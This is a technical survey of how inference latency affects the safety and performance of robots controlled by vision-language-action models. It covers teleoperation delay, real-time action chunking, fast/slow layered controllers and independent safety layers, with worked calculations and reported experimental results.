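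Every operation required a bedside surgeon who could complete it alone, and the staff had rehearsed handing over to that surgeon. The remote surgeon was to hand over if the delay or picture quality seemed unsafe, if video or control failed and did not return, or if the patient needed immediate local treatment. The rules set no maximum delay, so the remote surgeon had to judge when a delay was unsafe.

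The handover illustrates why a fallback should not depend on the connection that has failed. The bedside surgeon could see the patient directly and decide what to do next, but a robot in a home usually has no expert beside it. One successful handover does not establish how reliable the procedure is.

### Force feedback and passivity

Force feedback could have warned Black's students that they were pressing too hard. It makes the operator's handle push back when the remote arm touches something. With a delay, however, the push arrives late and can make the handle and arm shake. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot on the International Space Station that gave its operator detailed force feedback over a link with a delay of about 20 ms. On an earlier space robot, a delay of 6–7 seconds made force feedback impractical.

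The shaking can start because a delayed force may return more energy than the operator put in. Suppose an operator pushes a handle 1 cm forward at 10 cm per second, which makes the remote arm press on an object with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, and then pulls the handle back at the same speed. Without a delay, the operator does 0.05 joules of work pushing the handle forward and gets the same amount back as it returns.

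Now suppose the force reaches the handle 50 ms late. The operator feels nothing for the first half of the push and puts only 0.0125 joules into the whole push. On the way back, the handle pushes back with the stronger forces from a moment earlier and returns 0.075 joules, six times as much. Unless friction or the operator's hand absorbs the extra energy, the next movement is larger, and the shaking can grow.

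A device is passive if it can never give out more energy than it has taken in and stored. Ordinary springs are passive, but the delayed spring in this example is not. *Bilateral control of teleoperators with time delay* (Anderson and Spong, 1989) presents a control law that makes the link itself passive and keeps the system stable for any environment and any constant delay.

In a later form of the method, each side sends a combination of force *F* and speed *v*, called a wave, instead of sending them separately. The wave leaving the handle is *u* and the wave returning to it is *w*:

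*u = (F + bv) / √(2b)* and *w = (F − bv) / √(2b)*

The designer chooses the constant *b*. The power flowing from the handle into the link, *F · v*, then equals *u²/2 − w²/2*, so each wave carries its own share of the energy. A constant delay makes that energy arrive later but cannot increase it. If the delay grows during a movement, the link stretches the wave over a longer time and may deliver more energy than it received, so the system needs additional protection against jitter.

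Passivity makes the force feedback less accurate. When the operator starts to move the handle from rest, *w* is zero and *F* equals *bv* until the first returning wave arrives. During that time, the handle resists in proportion to its speed, whether the remote arm is moving freely or has just hit a steel plate.

A passive link prevents the delay from adding energy, but an operator or a VLA can still push the arm into someone, so the limits on force and speed discussed earlier remain necessary.

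### How far does the comparison with VLAs go?

Synchronous execution resembles move and wait and has the same weakness with moving targets. However, people using move and wait adjust the length of each movement. Black's students made large movements while carrying an object and small ones when positioning it. A robot with a fixed execution horizon carries out the same number of actions before each pause, however much precision the task requires.

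People also slow down and try to predict the result of their commands. A VLA does this only if its training or the surrounding software makes it. On VLALagBench, for example, π0.5 hardly adapted its speed to the target's. Demonstrations recorded without a delay contain no examples of people slowing down to cope with one.

Software could handle some of this better than a person. Adams describes how a remote driver must look at an old picture, remember the commands sent since then, and work out where the vehicle will be when the next command arrives. A robot can record the time of every image and command and calculate that position directly, as in predictor feedback. It can also measure a 250 ms delay that a person might mistake for sluggish controls, and slow down in response.

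The delays in these studies also differ from inference latency because they were added to the operator's own reaction time, which Adams puts at a quarter of a second or more. With 200 ms of added delay, a person would need at least 450 ms to respond to something unexpected. A VLA's latency replaces the human reaction time, so a robot with 200 ms of latency could respond sooner. But if it started a new model run only every 500 ms (25 actions at 50 Hz), its worst-case reaction time would be 700 ms.

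Researchers can therefore use human thresholds to choose which delays to test, but not to set limits for a model. Delays between about 70 and 400 ms deserve close attention, especially with moving targets. The tests should record errors as well as completion times, because the people in the surgical experiment slowed down well before their errors rose sharply, but a robot may keep its usual speed even as its errors increase.

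## Can a robot keep moving safely while its model computes?

A robot can keep moving smoothly while its model computes, even with a latency of about 300 ms, if each new chunk of actions continues the motion already under way. Several methods achieve this, and some also help robots hit moving targets. None can predict that a person will step in after the latest camera image.

### Why the motion jumps between chunks

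In naive asynchronous execution, the simplest form, the robot switches to each new chunk as soon as it arrives. Suppose a gripper is moving right at 20 cm per second and the model takes 100 ms. The model plans from the gripper's position in the image, but the gripper has moved 2 cm further by the time the chunk arrives. If the robot started with the chunk's first target position, it would try to move back 2 cm in one 20 ms control step, a speed of 1 m/s.

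Skipping the actions whose time has passed prevents this jump only if the robot has meanwhile moved as the new plan assumed. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives an example in which it has not, because the old chunk takes the robot over an obstacle and the new one, arriving seven control steps later, takes it underneath. Either path avoids the obstacle, but switching partway requires a violent acceleration. Averaging the two chunks reduces the acceleration but may steer the robot into the obstacle.

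Even if the switch between chunks is perfectly smooth, the actions the robot executes while the model computes may no longer suit the scene, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*. These actions come from the previous chunk, which the model planned from an older image than the one it is now processing.

### Real-time chunking

Black, Galliker and Levine's method, real-time chunking (RTC), makes each new chunk fit the old one:

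1. The robot starts a new model run after executing a minimum number of actions since the last run began (25 in the real-robot experiments).
2. It forecasts how many control steps the run will take, using the longest of the last ten delays.
3. It freezes that many actions at the start of the new chunk, setting them to the old actions that will run in the meantime.
4. The model generates the rest of the chunk to fit. At each denoising step, the algorithm estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old one and pushes it toward the old actions.
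5. The robot switches to the new chunk when it is ready, at the action that is due next.

Image-editing software fills in a missing part of a photograph in a similar way. The push is strongest for the frozen actions and fades over the rest of the overlap between chunks. With 50-action chunks, a new model run every 25 actions and a delay of six steps, the first six actions have a weight of 1, the seventh 0.88 and the sixteenth 0.19. The last 25 have a weight of 0. If the push applied only to a few frozen actions, the model might still switch to a different path.

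The old chunk must contain enough actions to last until the new one arrives. In this example, it can cover a delay of up to 25 steps, or 500 ms.

The forecast of the inference delay also matters. *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026), a robot model that uses RTC, forecasts with the average of the last ten inference times instead of the longest. If nine runs took 100 ms and one took 200 ms, the average would be 110 ms, and another 200 ms run would far exceed it. The robot would then execute old actions that the new chunk had to match only loosely, so the jump could return. Using the longest recent delay makes this less likely but cannot rule it out.

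Black and colleagues tested RTC on two-armed robots running π0.5, using six tasks that included lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry. The 480 episodes, some with 100 or 200 ms of added latency, took 28 hours of robot time. As latency grew, the robots completed less work per minute under synchronous execution but not under RTC, even with 200 ms added. Two methods that averaged overlapping chunks could not run with added latency because the arms oscillated strongly enough to trigger the protective stop.

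RTC was faster than synchronous execution even after the researchers subtracted the pauses, so the robots probably made fewer mistakes. However, the objects in these tasks mostly stayed still unless a robot moved them, which limits the harm from acting on an old image. RTC also increased the model's computing time from 76 to 97 ms.

### Learning to continue a plan

A model can instead learn during training to continue a chunk that is already running. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) chose a random delay for each training example. They gave the model the demonstrated actions from the delay period and trained it to produce only the actions that followed.

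The training-time version needs no extra computation when the robot runs. Its total latency on a remote server was 108 ms, compared with 135 ms for the original. Robots built cardboard boxes and made espresso about equally well with both versions, and both were faster than synchronous execution. In simulation, the training-time version succeeded more often than the original at delays of two or more control steps.

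Developers have to retrain the model and choose the range of delays in advance (0 to 200 ms for the two real tasks). The new chunk also matches only the frozen actions, without the gradual fade. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) restored the fade. In simulation, one setting reduced jerk at long delays by 9.6% but lowered the overall success rate from 81.5% to 78.1%.

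A physical arm sorting metal parts succeeded in 6 of 10 trials with naive execution, 9 with training-time RTC and 8 with the added fade. Ten trials are too few to rank the methods reliably, but under naive execution the arm sometimes swung back and forth or stalled.

### Telling the model where the robot will be

*VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the model the current image and the position the robot is expected to be in when the new actions start. This is a form of predictor feedback.

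The researchers found that current VLAs make too little use of the robot's position, so they fine-tuned the models on images paired with positions and actions from slightly later in the same demonstration. Because one image could go with several correct actions, the model had to use the position to choose among them. Learning was slower at first, but after 30,000 training steps π0.5 scored 96.6% on LIBERO under synchronous execution, compared with 96.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. The method adds almost no computing time during operation.

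On a real robot, π0.5 with VLASH returned 11 of 20 ping-pong serves, while synchronous execution, naive asynchronous execution and RTC returned none. In a whack-a-mole game, VLASH averaged 28.8 hits per round, compared with 11.0 for RTC and 3.2 for synchronous execution. The model ran about 15 times a second on a laptop, which is faster than most robot boards can run it.

### Correcting every action

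A2C2 (Asynchronous Action Chunk Correction) adds a small network that adjusts each action just before the robot executes it. The network receives the planned action, its place in the chunk and the newest observation. If the plan moves a gripper 5 mm to the right but the mug has shifted farther right, the network might add another 2 mm.

*Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) tested A2C2 on 12 tasks in Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator. The tasks, also used in earlier work on RTC, involve throwing, catching and balancing. The simulated robots control forces, so they cannot simply hold their position while the model computes.

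| Delay (control steps) | Naive asynchronous | RTC | A2C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8% | 90.9% | 90.3% |
| 1 | 78.1% | 88.2% | 89.5% |
| 2 | 75.7% | 84.1% | 87.4% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 74.8% | 87.4% |
| 4 | 51.2% | 62.9% | 86.5% |

Tang and colleagues report 81.7% for VLASH on these tasks at a delay of four steps. A2C2's results in Kinetix probably overstate what it could do on a physical robot, because the correction network receives the exact position of every object. A robot has to estimate those positions from camera images, which also arrive late.

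A2C2 does not require retraining the VLA, but developers have to train its correction network on the same demonstrations. The network can therefore learn to follow a shifted mug, but nothing trains it to avoid a hand unless the demonstrations include one. Its corrections may also be too small for an emergency. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) describes a different method for reacting within a chunk, and reports that when the robot missed a moving object, most corrections were small variations on the current movement rather than the expected switch to a new behaviour.

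### Four methods under one setup

*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, published in May 2026, compares VLASH, A2C2 and both versions of RTC using the same base models and training data. All the tests were in simulation. On ten Kinetix tasks with a delay of eight steps, A2C2 succeeded more than 90% of the time, while naive execution fell below 40%.

The ranking changed on LIBERO, where SmolVLA controlled a simulated arm. The robot used 50-action chunks with delays of up to 20 control steps, or 400 ms at 50 Hz. The success rates below are approximate averages over 40 tasks, and the times are for an RTX 3090.

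| Method | Success with no delay | Success at 20 steps | Time per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive asynchronous | 61% | 10–12% | 405 ms |
| RTC | 75% | 20% | 470 ms |
| Training-time RTC (trained on delays up to 8 steps) | 60% | 25% | 403 ms |
| VLASH (trained on delays up to 16 steps) | 57–61% | 56% | Not timed |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% | 412 ms |

VLASH had an unrealistic advantage in this test because it received the robot's true future position from recorded data instead of a forecast. Training it for long delays made it less accurate at short ones in Kinetix. A2C2's correction takes only 7 ms, but the robot repeats it for every action, which raises the total computation per chunk by 75%.

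A2C2 performed best at delays of four steps or more, probably because it is the only one of the four methods that uses new observations within a chunk. However, only the robot moves in LIBERO, so A2C2 was correcting the robot's own errors. The result therefore does not show that A2C2 reacts well to people. The comparison also used constant delays, whereas delays in a real system vary.

### Learning by trial and error

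Demonstrations alone don't teach a robot the results of its delayed actions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) let the robot practise with the delay and rewarded it for completing the task. The VLA proposes several action chunks while the robot keeps moving. Just before the next chunk starts, a small network edits the proposals using the latest observation, and another network picks the one most likely to succeed.

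In Kinetix, this method succeeded 96.2% of the time with a delay of four steps, compared with 81.7% for a version with training-time RTC but without the last-moment edits. The researchers also tested it on a real robot, which had to balance a ball on a plate, pick a block off a turntable, take an object from another moving arm and kick a ball past a moving defender. Latency was about 67 ms for the turntable task and 167 ms for the others.

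After at most ten minutes of practice data per task, the average success rate rose from 42% to 97%. This is the strongest real-robot evidence here that training can compensate for delay when other things are moving. However, the reward counted only success, so training did not directly discourage the robot from hitting people. The edits also have a fixed maximum size, which could prevent a full reversal. The robot makes only one edit per chunk, so if something happens just after an edit, it can't adjust until the next one.

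### What the robot cannot forecast

These methods, like predictor feedback in general, can forecast the robot's own motion because its commands are known, but they can't forecast the arrival of a person. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the future environment is unknown. At most, a model can learn from demonstrations how something already in view, such as a ball, usually moves during the delay.

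A robot can also move more smoothly without reacting faster. Lu and colleagues argue that work on real-time VLAs has focused on smoothness between chunks and often overlooked reaction. In the original RTC experiments, the robot started a model run every 25 control steps with a delay of about six steps, so its worst-case reaction time was about 620 ms, plus any camera and motor delays not already included. Adding 200 ms of latency raised this to about 820 ms, although the robot completed just as much work per minute.

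RTC can also prolong a mistaken movement. Suppose an arm is moving toward a hand at 0.5 m/s, and the hand first appears in the image that starts a new run. With a delay of six steps, the arm moves another 6 cm before it can use the new chunk, as it would under any asynchronous method. RTC then also pulls the next 19 actions toward the old plan, strongly at first. This pull prevents needless switching between two paths around an obstacle, but it could also weaken a swerve away from the hand. The RTC experiments did not measure this effect. The training-time version should be less affected because it has to match only the frozen actions.

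If the arm touches someone partway through a chunk, the joint controllers keep pushing toward their target positions, whether or not that is appropriate (*Neuro Inspired Robotics*, 2026).

One could measure how much latency reduces safety by comparing the robot's delayed actions with what the same model would do if it could respond to the current image instantly. *Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution Alignment* (2026) centers its analysis on this comparison. Scenes in which a hand has just appeared would be a useful test, because a large difference in a few dangerous moments may barely change average performance.

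### The case for continuous motion

Supporters of asynchronous execution can reply that pauses and jerks are hazards too. A sudden stop can spill a hot drink, and a balancing robot cannot pause at all. In the RTC experiments, poorly joined chunks made the arms oscillate until they shut down. On VLALagBench, pauses caused much of the drop in success with moving targets.

Continuous replanning can shorten reaction time. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) puts the reaction time with RTC at 50–70 ms, the time for one run of π0, compared with 1,000 ms for executing a full chunk. The worst case with RTC is about twice as long if the robot starts each run as soon as the last one ends, and longer if it waits between runs, as the robots in the original RTC experiments did.

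Tang and colleagues calculate the worst case for a fast version of π0.5 with one camera on an RTX 4090. The worst case is 565 ms for a synchronous robot that executes 25 actions per chunk, 108 ms for continuous replanning with RTC, and 65 ms with VLASH. Most of the gain comes from running the model more often. If the robot with VLASH ran the model only once every 25 actions, its worst case would be about 532 ms.

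Methods that join chunks smoothly, such as RTC, make frequent replanning practical. In Sendai and colleagues' Kinetix results with a one-step delay, replanning at every step instead of every second step lowered the success rate of naive execution from 83.7% to 78.1%, but raised that of RTC slightly, from 87.5% to 88.2%. RTC may therefore improve safety indirectly by letting the robot use new images more often.

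This argument weakens as latency grows. Two consecutive runs of π0 take about half a second on a Jetson Thor and 1.8 seconds on a Jetson Orin, at the latencies given earlier. Running the model continuously also uses more power and produces more heat.

A robot could save computation by replanning often only when it needs to. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) suggests committing to actions for longer while the robot moves through free space and checking earlier near contact or after unexpected motion. Existing asynchronous methods typically run the model continuously or at a fixed rate, according to *React When You Need To* (2026). Wu and colleagues describe an exception, CheckVLA, which predicts how the robot's observations should change and repairs the rest of the chunk if the real ones differ substantially. To protect a person, this check must be fast and must not miss a hand.

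### Moving faster along the same path

Robots controlled by VLAs usually move at the cautious speed of their human demonstrators. *Same Path, Less Time* (Chen, 2026) presents a method for following the planned path faster without retraining the model. At double speed, each command combines two planned movements. The robot returns to normal speed while its gripper opens or closes, because otherwise the arm could move on before the fingers had closed.

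Simply combining an existing speed-up method with asynchronous execution cut π0.5's successes from 45 to 20 out of 50. The robot lost track of how much of each plan it had executed, so it repeated or skipped movements. Chen's method records this progress and starts each new chunk at the matching point. It also limits the speed so that the robot does not run out of actions:

*highest speed-up = (actions in a chunk − planned actions before a new run) ÷ (2 × delay in control steps)*

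When the model produces 50-action chunks, starts a new run after eight actions and has a delay of eight steps, the speed limit is about 2.6 times normal. The tests used lower limits of 1.5 times normal speed for π0.5 and twice for SmolVLA. In simulation, the method completed 33% more tasks in a given time with π0.5 and 104% more with SmolVLA than the best alternative for each model. With targets moving at 0.06 m/s, the method showed no clear advantage over asynchronous execution at normal speed, with success rates of 47.5% and 48.3%.

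Moving faster shortens the robot's reaction time, because it uses up its planned actions sooner and so takes new images sooner. With Chen's 50 ms control steps, a two-step delay and a new model run eight planned actions after each switch, the worst-case reaction time falls from 600 ms at normal speed to about 470 ms at 1.5 times that speed. But an arm that normally moves at 0.4 m/s now moves at 0.6 m/s, so it travels about 28 cm before reacting instead of 24 cm. Its braking distance and impact energy both rise by a factor of 2.25.

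The same approach could slow a robot down when someone comes near, although Chen did not test speeds below normal. At half speed, the arm would take twice as long to use up the eight planned actions, and its worst-case reaction time would grow to one second, during which it would travel 20 cm. If the robot instead kept taking images at the usual times, it would react within 600 ms and travel 12 cm.

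## Does a fast controller under a slow planner solve the problem?

A fast controller solves only part of the problem. A small, fast model can adjust a robot's movements many times while a large model is still interpreting the scene, so the robot reacts sooner to anything the small model can sense and has learned to handle. If the right response depends on the large model, the robot may have to wait as long as it would with the large model alone.

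### Three layers in one robot

Helix 02, which the humanoid robot company Figure announced in January 2026, divides control among three neural networks. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, System 2 interprets the scene and the user's words and sets goals, such as carrying bowls to a counter. System 1 uses these goals and the latest sensor readings to set a target position for every joint 200 times a second. System 0 sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second so that the joints follow those targets and the robot stays balanced.

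| Layer | What it receives | What it can correct without waiting for the layer above |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Camera images and language | A wrong object or a wrong order of steps |
| System 1 | Head and palm cameras, fingertip touch, joint positions, the latest goal | A cup that has moved, a grip that is slipping |
| System 0 | Joint positions, body motion, the latest joint targets | A loss of balance, a joint that lags behind its target |

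System 0 has no camera input, but it doesn't need any to stay upright, and its fast local loop avoids the delay limit calculated earlier for balancing bodies. In *HIPC*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a similar pair for another humanoid, with a planner running twice a second above a controller running 50 times a second. The controller keeps following the last plan while the planner computes. Both work from a given goal and the robot's own position and motion, so the robot can recover from a push but cannot detect a hand in its way.

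Figure's numbers are command rates, not reaction times, and System 1 works from a goal that is already out of date. Figure's *Helix* (2025) describes the first version, in which System 2 had 7 billion parameters and ran seven to nine times a second. System 1, with 80 million parameters, read the latest result from shared memory without waiting for a new one. If System 2 started each run as soon as the last one ended, each result was 110–140 ms old on arrival and 220–290 ms old when the next one replaced it. Figure included a matching time offset in training, so System 1 learned from outdated goals.

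Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a model split between a large backbone in the cloud and a small action decoder on the robot's own computer. The developers cut the backbone's response time from seconds to under 160 ms, and going from observation to action chunk took about 250 ms in total. The robot still received 50 commands a second, but even the first command in each chunk was based on an observation about a quarter of a second old.

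### Separating two delays

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, distinguish two delays that a single model combines. The action delay is the time from the newest image to the actions computed from it. Those actions also rely on the large model's interpretation of the scene, and the context delay is how much older that interpretation is than the newest image.

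DASH runs a vision-language model and a smaller action network as separate programs, each at its own rate. After each run, the vision-language model publishes its context, a set of internal features that describe the scene and the task. The action network processes a fresh camera image with its own image encoder and combines the result with the newest available context, without ever waiting for the larger model. *RAVEL* also gives its action network a separate path for fresh images.

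On an RTX 4090, preparing an image took 15 ms and the action network took 35 ms. The vision-language model took between 53 and 193 ms, depending on its size. A system that runs all three steps in sequence therefore slows down as the model grows, while DASH produces new actions every 50 ms at every size.

Wang and colleagues tested both on 50 simulated two-armed tasks, with 250 episodes per setting. The simulation kept running during inference. They also tested DASH's separate clocks with a model trained in the ordinary way, on images and context from the same moment.

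| Size of vision-language model | Updates per second, in sequence | Updates per second, DASH | Success, in sequence | Success, separate clocks with ordinary training | Success, DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 9.7 | 20 | 64.5% | 61.8% | 65.5% |
| 2 billion | 7.6 | 20 | 66.4% | 65.5% | 69.1% |
| 4 billion | 5.5 | 20 | 63.6% | 62.3% | 69.5% |
| 8 billion | 4.1 | 20 | 62.7% | 62.7% | 65.9% |

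The results support the claim that control speed no longer depends on planner size. The gain in success is less certain. With 250 episodes per setting, chance alone could produce a difference of about eight percentage points, though DASH did better in all four comparisons. The largest model also did no better than the smallest, so the experiment gives little evidence that a robot benefits from the larger planners that DASH makes practical.

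Removing the wait did not raise success until the researchers trained the action network on current images, each paired with context from a randomly chosen earlier moment.

Giving the action network fresh images through its own encoder also helped, raising the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 55.0% to 69.5%. Part of this gain may come from training the encoder on robot images rather than from the images' freshness, since a version without the encoder reached 62.6% when the researchers retrained the whole vision-language model.

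On a real humanoid, DASH picked up and placed an object in 23 of 24 attempts, compared with 16 of 24 for the sequential system. The two systems also joined successive action chunks differently, and Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to that. Little besides the robot moved in these tasks.

DASH's reaction time is longest when something happens just after both of its parts have taken in an image. In that case, the published timings for the largest model imply that new actions are ready within two cycles of the action network, or 100 ms, if that network can respond by itself. If the response depends on the vision-language model, that model has to finish its current run and complete another, which together take 386 ms. The action network may then need another 100 ms to use the result, for a total of 486 ms. A sequential system that runs continuously has the same worst case, because it needs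 at most two runs of 243 ms.

### What outdated context costs

*Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured this drawback by refreshing the context less often. The simulated robot replanned every half second on ten LIBERO tasks, with 500 episodes per setting.

| Training | Success, context refreshed every 0.2 s | Every 1 s | Every 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 82.9% | 61.4% |
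| With outdated context | Not tested | 92.5% | 91.8% |
| Also with the context's age as an input | Not tested | 94.5% | 92.9% |
| Also with parts of old images hidden | Not tested | 95.9% | 95.5% |

With a two-second refresh, the context behind each plan was between 0 and 1.5 seconds old, and 0.75 seconds on average. Context this old cut the ordinary model's success by 36 points, even though nothing moved unless the robot moved it. Old context can contradict the current image, for instance by indicating that a bowl is on the table when the gripper is already holding it. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) describes a related problem, in which outdated context makes it unclear how far the task has progressed.

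When the fast part replanned every 50 ms instead of every 500 ms, with the context still refreshed every two seconds, the ordinary model's success rate fell from 61.4% to 26.9%. The fully trained model's rate fell only from 95.5% to 91.4%, and reached 97.1% when software also smoothed the joins between chunks.

Training can therefore teach a fast controller to rely less on old context, but it cannot supply missing information. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no representation of what has happened since the last refresh. A new image may show that a person has picked up a knife, but if only the large model can recognize why that matters, the robot will not respond until the next refresh.

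### Should the fast part wait?

Two-layer systems differ in how closely the timing of the fast layer depends on the slow one. *Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation* (Zou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes synchronous designs, in which the fast layer waits for every slow update, and designs in which the fast layer runs a fixed number of times per update. In the paper's system, DuoCore-FS, neither layer waits for the other. The slow layer runs one to three times a second and the fast layer 25 to 30 times.

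A real robot running DuoCore-FS filled a cup with popcorn in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 17 of 20 for π0, which ran at less than half the speed. With the cup in unfamiliar places, DuoCore-FS succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and π0 in 1 of 10.

The researchers also ran 24 trials in which the cup had fallen over, was upside down or had disappeared. The correct response was to return to a resting position and wait. DuoCore-FS did this in 23 trials and π0 in 22, so the faster updates made no clear difference. The researchers did not score how quickly the robot responded.

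One advantage of waiting is that the image and the context always match. Waiting can work well even with a very slow planner if the problem doesn't change in the meantime. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a general-purpose reasoning model to guide a fast robot model. They added the same hidden error to every movement command, which kept pushing the simulated robot's hand off course. The reasoning model compared the commanded movements with the actual ones and described the correction needed.

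The robot held still for about eight seconds while it waited for each piece of advice. The success rate rose from 9% to 87%, and a successful attempt took a median of 55 seconds. When GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot without the fast model, it succeeded 78% of the time and needed 2.1 minutes. The advice was still useful after eight seconds because the error had not changed, but a person's hand would probably have moved in that time.

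The fast model also had to learn how to use the advice. When Zhang and colleagues added the advice to the instructions of a model that had not been trained to use it, success under a randomly chosen error fell from 42% to 16%. Even a correct report from the planner that a hand is on the left may therefore not help if the controller hasn't learned to act on it.

The fast and slow parts can run on independent clocks only if there is enough computing power for both. Leap-VLA ran both on one graphics card, where an ordinary request for actions took 26.7 ms. A request that coincided with a context refresh had to wait for both parts and took 73.9 ms. A worst-case calculation for a shared processor has to use the longer time. If the slow part ran continuously on the same card, the speed advantage would disappear. The first Helix avoided this by giving each part its own processor.

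### A hand in the path

Suppose an arm is moving toward a mug at 0.5 m/s when a person's hand appears 20 cm ahead and stays there. The robot has layers like those of Helix 02, with the timings of DASH's largest model. Camera and motor delays add the 66 ms measured earlier on a physical robot. Once the arm starts to brake, it needs about 4 cm to stop, as the arm in the separation example would at half its speed.

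| Layer | Can it detect the hand? | Longest time before braking starts | Distance travelled before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and balance controller | Only through contact | Contact comes first | At least 20 cm |
| Fast camera-based controller | Yes | 166 ms | 12 cm |
| Slow planner | Yes | 552 ms | 31 cm |

The fast controller could stop the arm 8 cm short of the hand, while the slow planner would respond too late. The joint controller cannot help before contact, and after contact it may keep pushing toward its target.

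These times hold only if the fast controller stops for the hand, and it may not if its training demonstrations never showed a hand in the way.

In a related experiment, Yang and colleagues told a robot to handle objects that were not there. With a model trained only on successful demonstrations, the robot kept moving in nearly every attempt, grasping unrelated objects or knocking things over. After the researchers added 240 training episodes in which the correct action was not to move, the robot still moved in about 41% of video frames.

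The robot stayed still in every attempt where the instruction did not match the scene, but only after further training in which the large model learned to describe the scene and judge whether it matched the instruction. The robot also completed all 20 attempts at feasible tasks. A developer could probably teach a robot to stop for hands in a similar way, although this experiment did not test that.

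An early version of the judging component blocked every task, even feasible ones, because all its training examples of mismatches came from the same scenes and it had learned to recognize those scenes. A robot trained to stop for hands could likewise learn to respond to the colour of a glove.

The right response to a hand also depends on the task. If the person is waiting to take the mug, the arm should approach the hand, but if the person is wiping the table, the arm should stay away. The two images may look much alike, so the fast controller needs the goal from the slow planner to distinguish them. If the person decides not to take the mug, the fast controller may keep moving toward the hand for another half second because its context still describes a handover.

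A fast layer therefore protects someone only if it has the information needed to respond to the hazard. Helix 02's fingertip sensors let System 1 detect a slipping glass and tighten its grip, and System 0 has the information to respond to a push. But a spoken "stop" goes through System 2, the slowest layer, unless engineers give it a separate route to the motors. A safety filter that measures the distance to any part of a person would not need information about the task.

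### When is longer reasoning worth the wait?

A robot that acts immediately on a bad plan may do more harm than one that waits for a good plan. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a VLA that made more progress on tasks with several steps, such as sorting clothes by colour, when it wrote out its reasoning before acting. In one run, a water bottle slipped from a humanoid's right hand and landed near its left, and the model's next written step was to pick it up with the left hand.

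Adding a separate planner helped more. The VLA alone scored at most 44% for progress on a set of long tasks, while the combined system often scored close to 80%. Replacing a general-purpose planner with one specialized for robots cut planning failures from 25.5% to 9%, but failures in carrying out the steps fell only from 13% to 9%.

In the same report, long reasoning failed when models had to judge from live video whether a step had succeeded. The slower models often gave answers that no longer matched the scene.

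Much of the reasoning may also be unnecessary. *DIRECT* (2026) compared two versions of an 8-billion-parameter planner, one of which reasons at length before it answers. The version without long reasoning did at least as well in 44% of cases, with less than 2% of the other's latency.

Whether the wait pays off depends on how soon the scene will change. Suppose a quick plan takes one second and is correct 70% of the time, while a carefully reasoned one takes eight seconds and is correct 90% of the time. If events that would spoil a plan occur at random, on average once every *m* seconds, then

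*chance of a correct and still valid plan = chance it is correct × e^(−planning time / m)*

With one such event every 30 seconds, the two plans are about equally good, at 68% and 69%. With one every 10 seconds, the quick plan is better, at 63% against 40%. In a room where nothing changes, the slow plan keeps its full advantage. The calculation assumes that the robot can wait safely, which may not be true if it is holding a hot pan over someone's arm.

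A robot can also learn when to spend more time. Li, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *ELASTIC*, trained a small network to decide how much computation a robot model should use for each action chunk. The network can add denoising steps, which make a movement more precise, or generate several candidate movements and let a separate scoring model choose the best. Its reward is

*expected task success − a × denoising steps − b × extra candidates*

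where *a* and *b* set the price of computation.

In a simulated task with a can, the network used more denoising steps for the grasp and more candidates just afterwards, when the robot could either carry the can to its goal or drop it off the table. It used few of either while the arm moved freely. On a real arm, π0.5 had to put a purple mug in a basket and ignore a blue one. The standard model succeeded in 45% of 20 attempts. A version that always compared ten candidates had a higher success rate, and ELASTIC matched that rate with 34% less latency.

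Much of that saving came from a simpler change, a fixed setting with ten candidates and two denoising steps instead of the usual ten. This setting did about as well as the full version and was faster than the standard model. Learning when to compute seemed to help mainly when the compute budget was very small.

ELASTIC's penalties for computation also stay the same whether or not anyone is nearby. The network tends to compute for longer around grasping and placing, so the robot may react most slowly when its gripper is close to an object that a person is also reaching for. To account for this, the penalty for delay would have to increase as the arm moves faster or gets closer to people.

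## Can a separate safety layer protect people when the model is late?

A separate safety layer can slow or stop a robot in time even when its VLA is late, provided the layer has its own sensors, a guaranteed response time and the power to override the VLA's commands. It protects people only from hazards it can detect and has rules for. A small program can keep a gripper 30 cm away from every solid object, but it usually takes a large model, which may be as slow as the VLA, to decide which objects the robot should touch and which of them could burn or cut someone.

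### A verified backup for an unverified controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can verify. The capable controller normally controls the system, and the simple one takes over when a monitor detects danger. Safety then does not depend on the capable controller being right or on time, so a VLA could be used as the capable controller.

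Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to self-driving cars in *Perception Simplex*. Their main driving software, Baidu's Apollo, recognizes objects with neural networks. A safety layer runs alongside it and finds obstacles with a geometric algorithm, using lidar (a laser distance sensor). The algorithm doesn't identify what it finds, because a car can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is. They cite a fatal crash in which driving software ignored a pedestrian because it kept changing the person's classification.

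Whenever either list of obstacles changes, the safety layer goes through three steps:

1. It checks whether the driving software has also found each obstacle on the safety layer's own list.
2. If the driving software has missed one, the safety layer checks whether the car could hit it within the time the car needs to stop.
3. If so, it applies the brakes and the car abandons its route.

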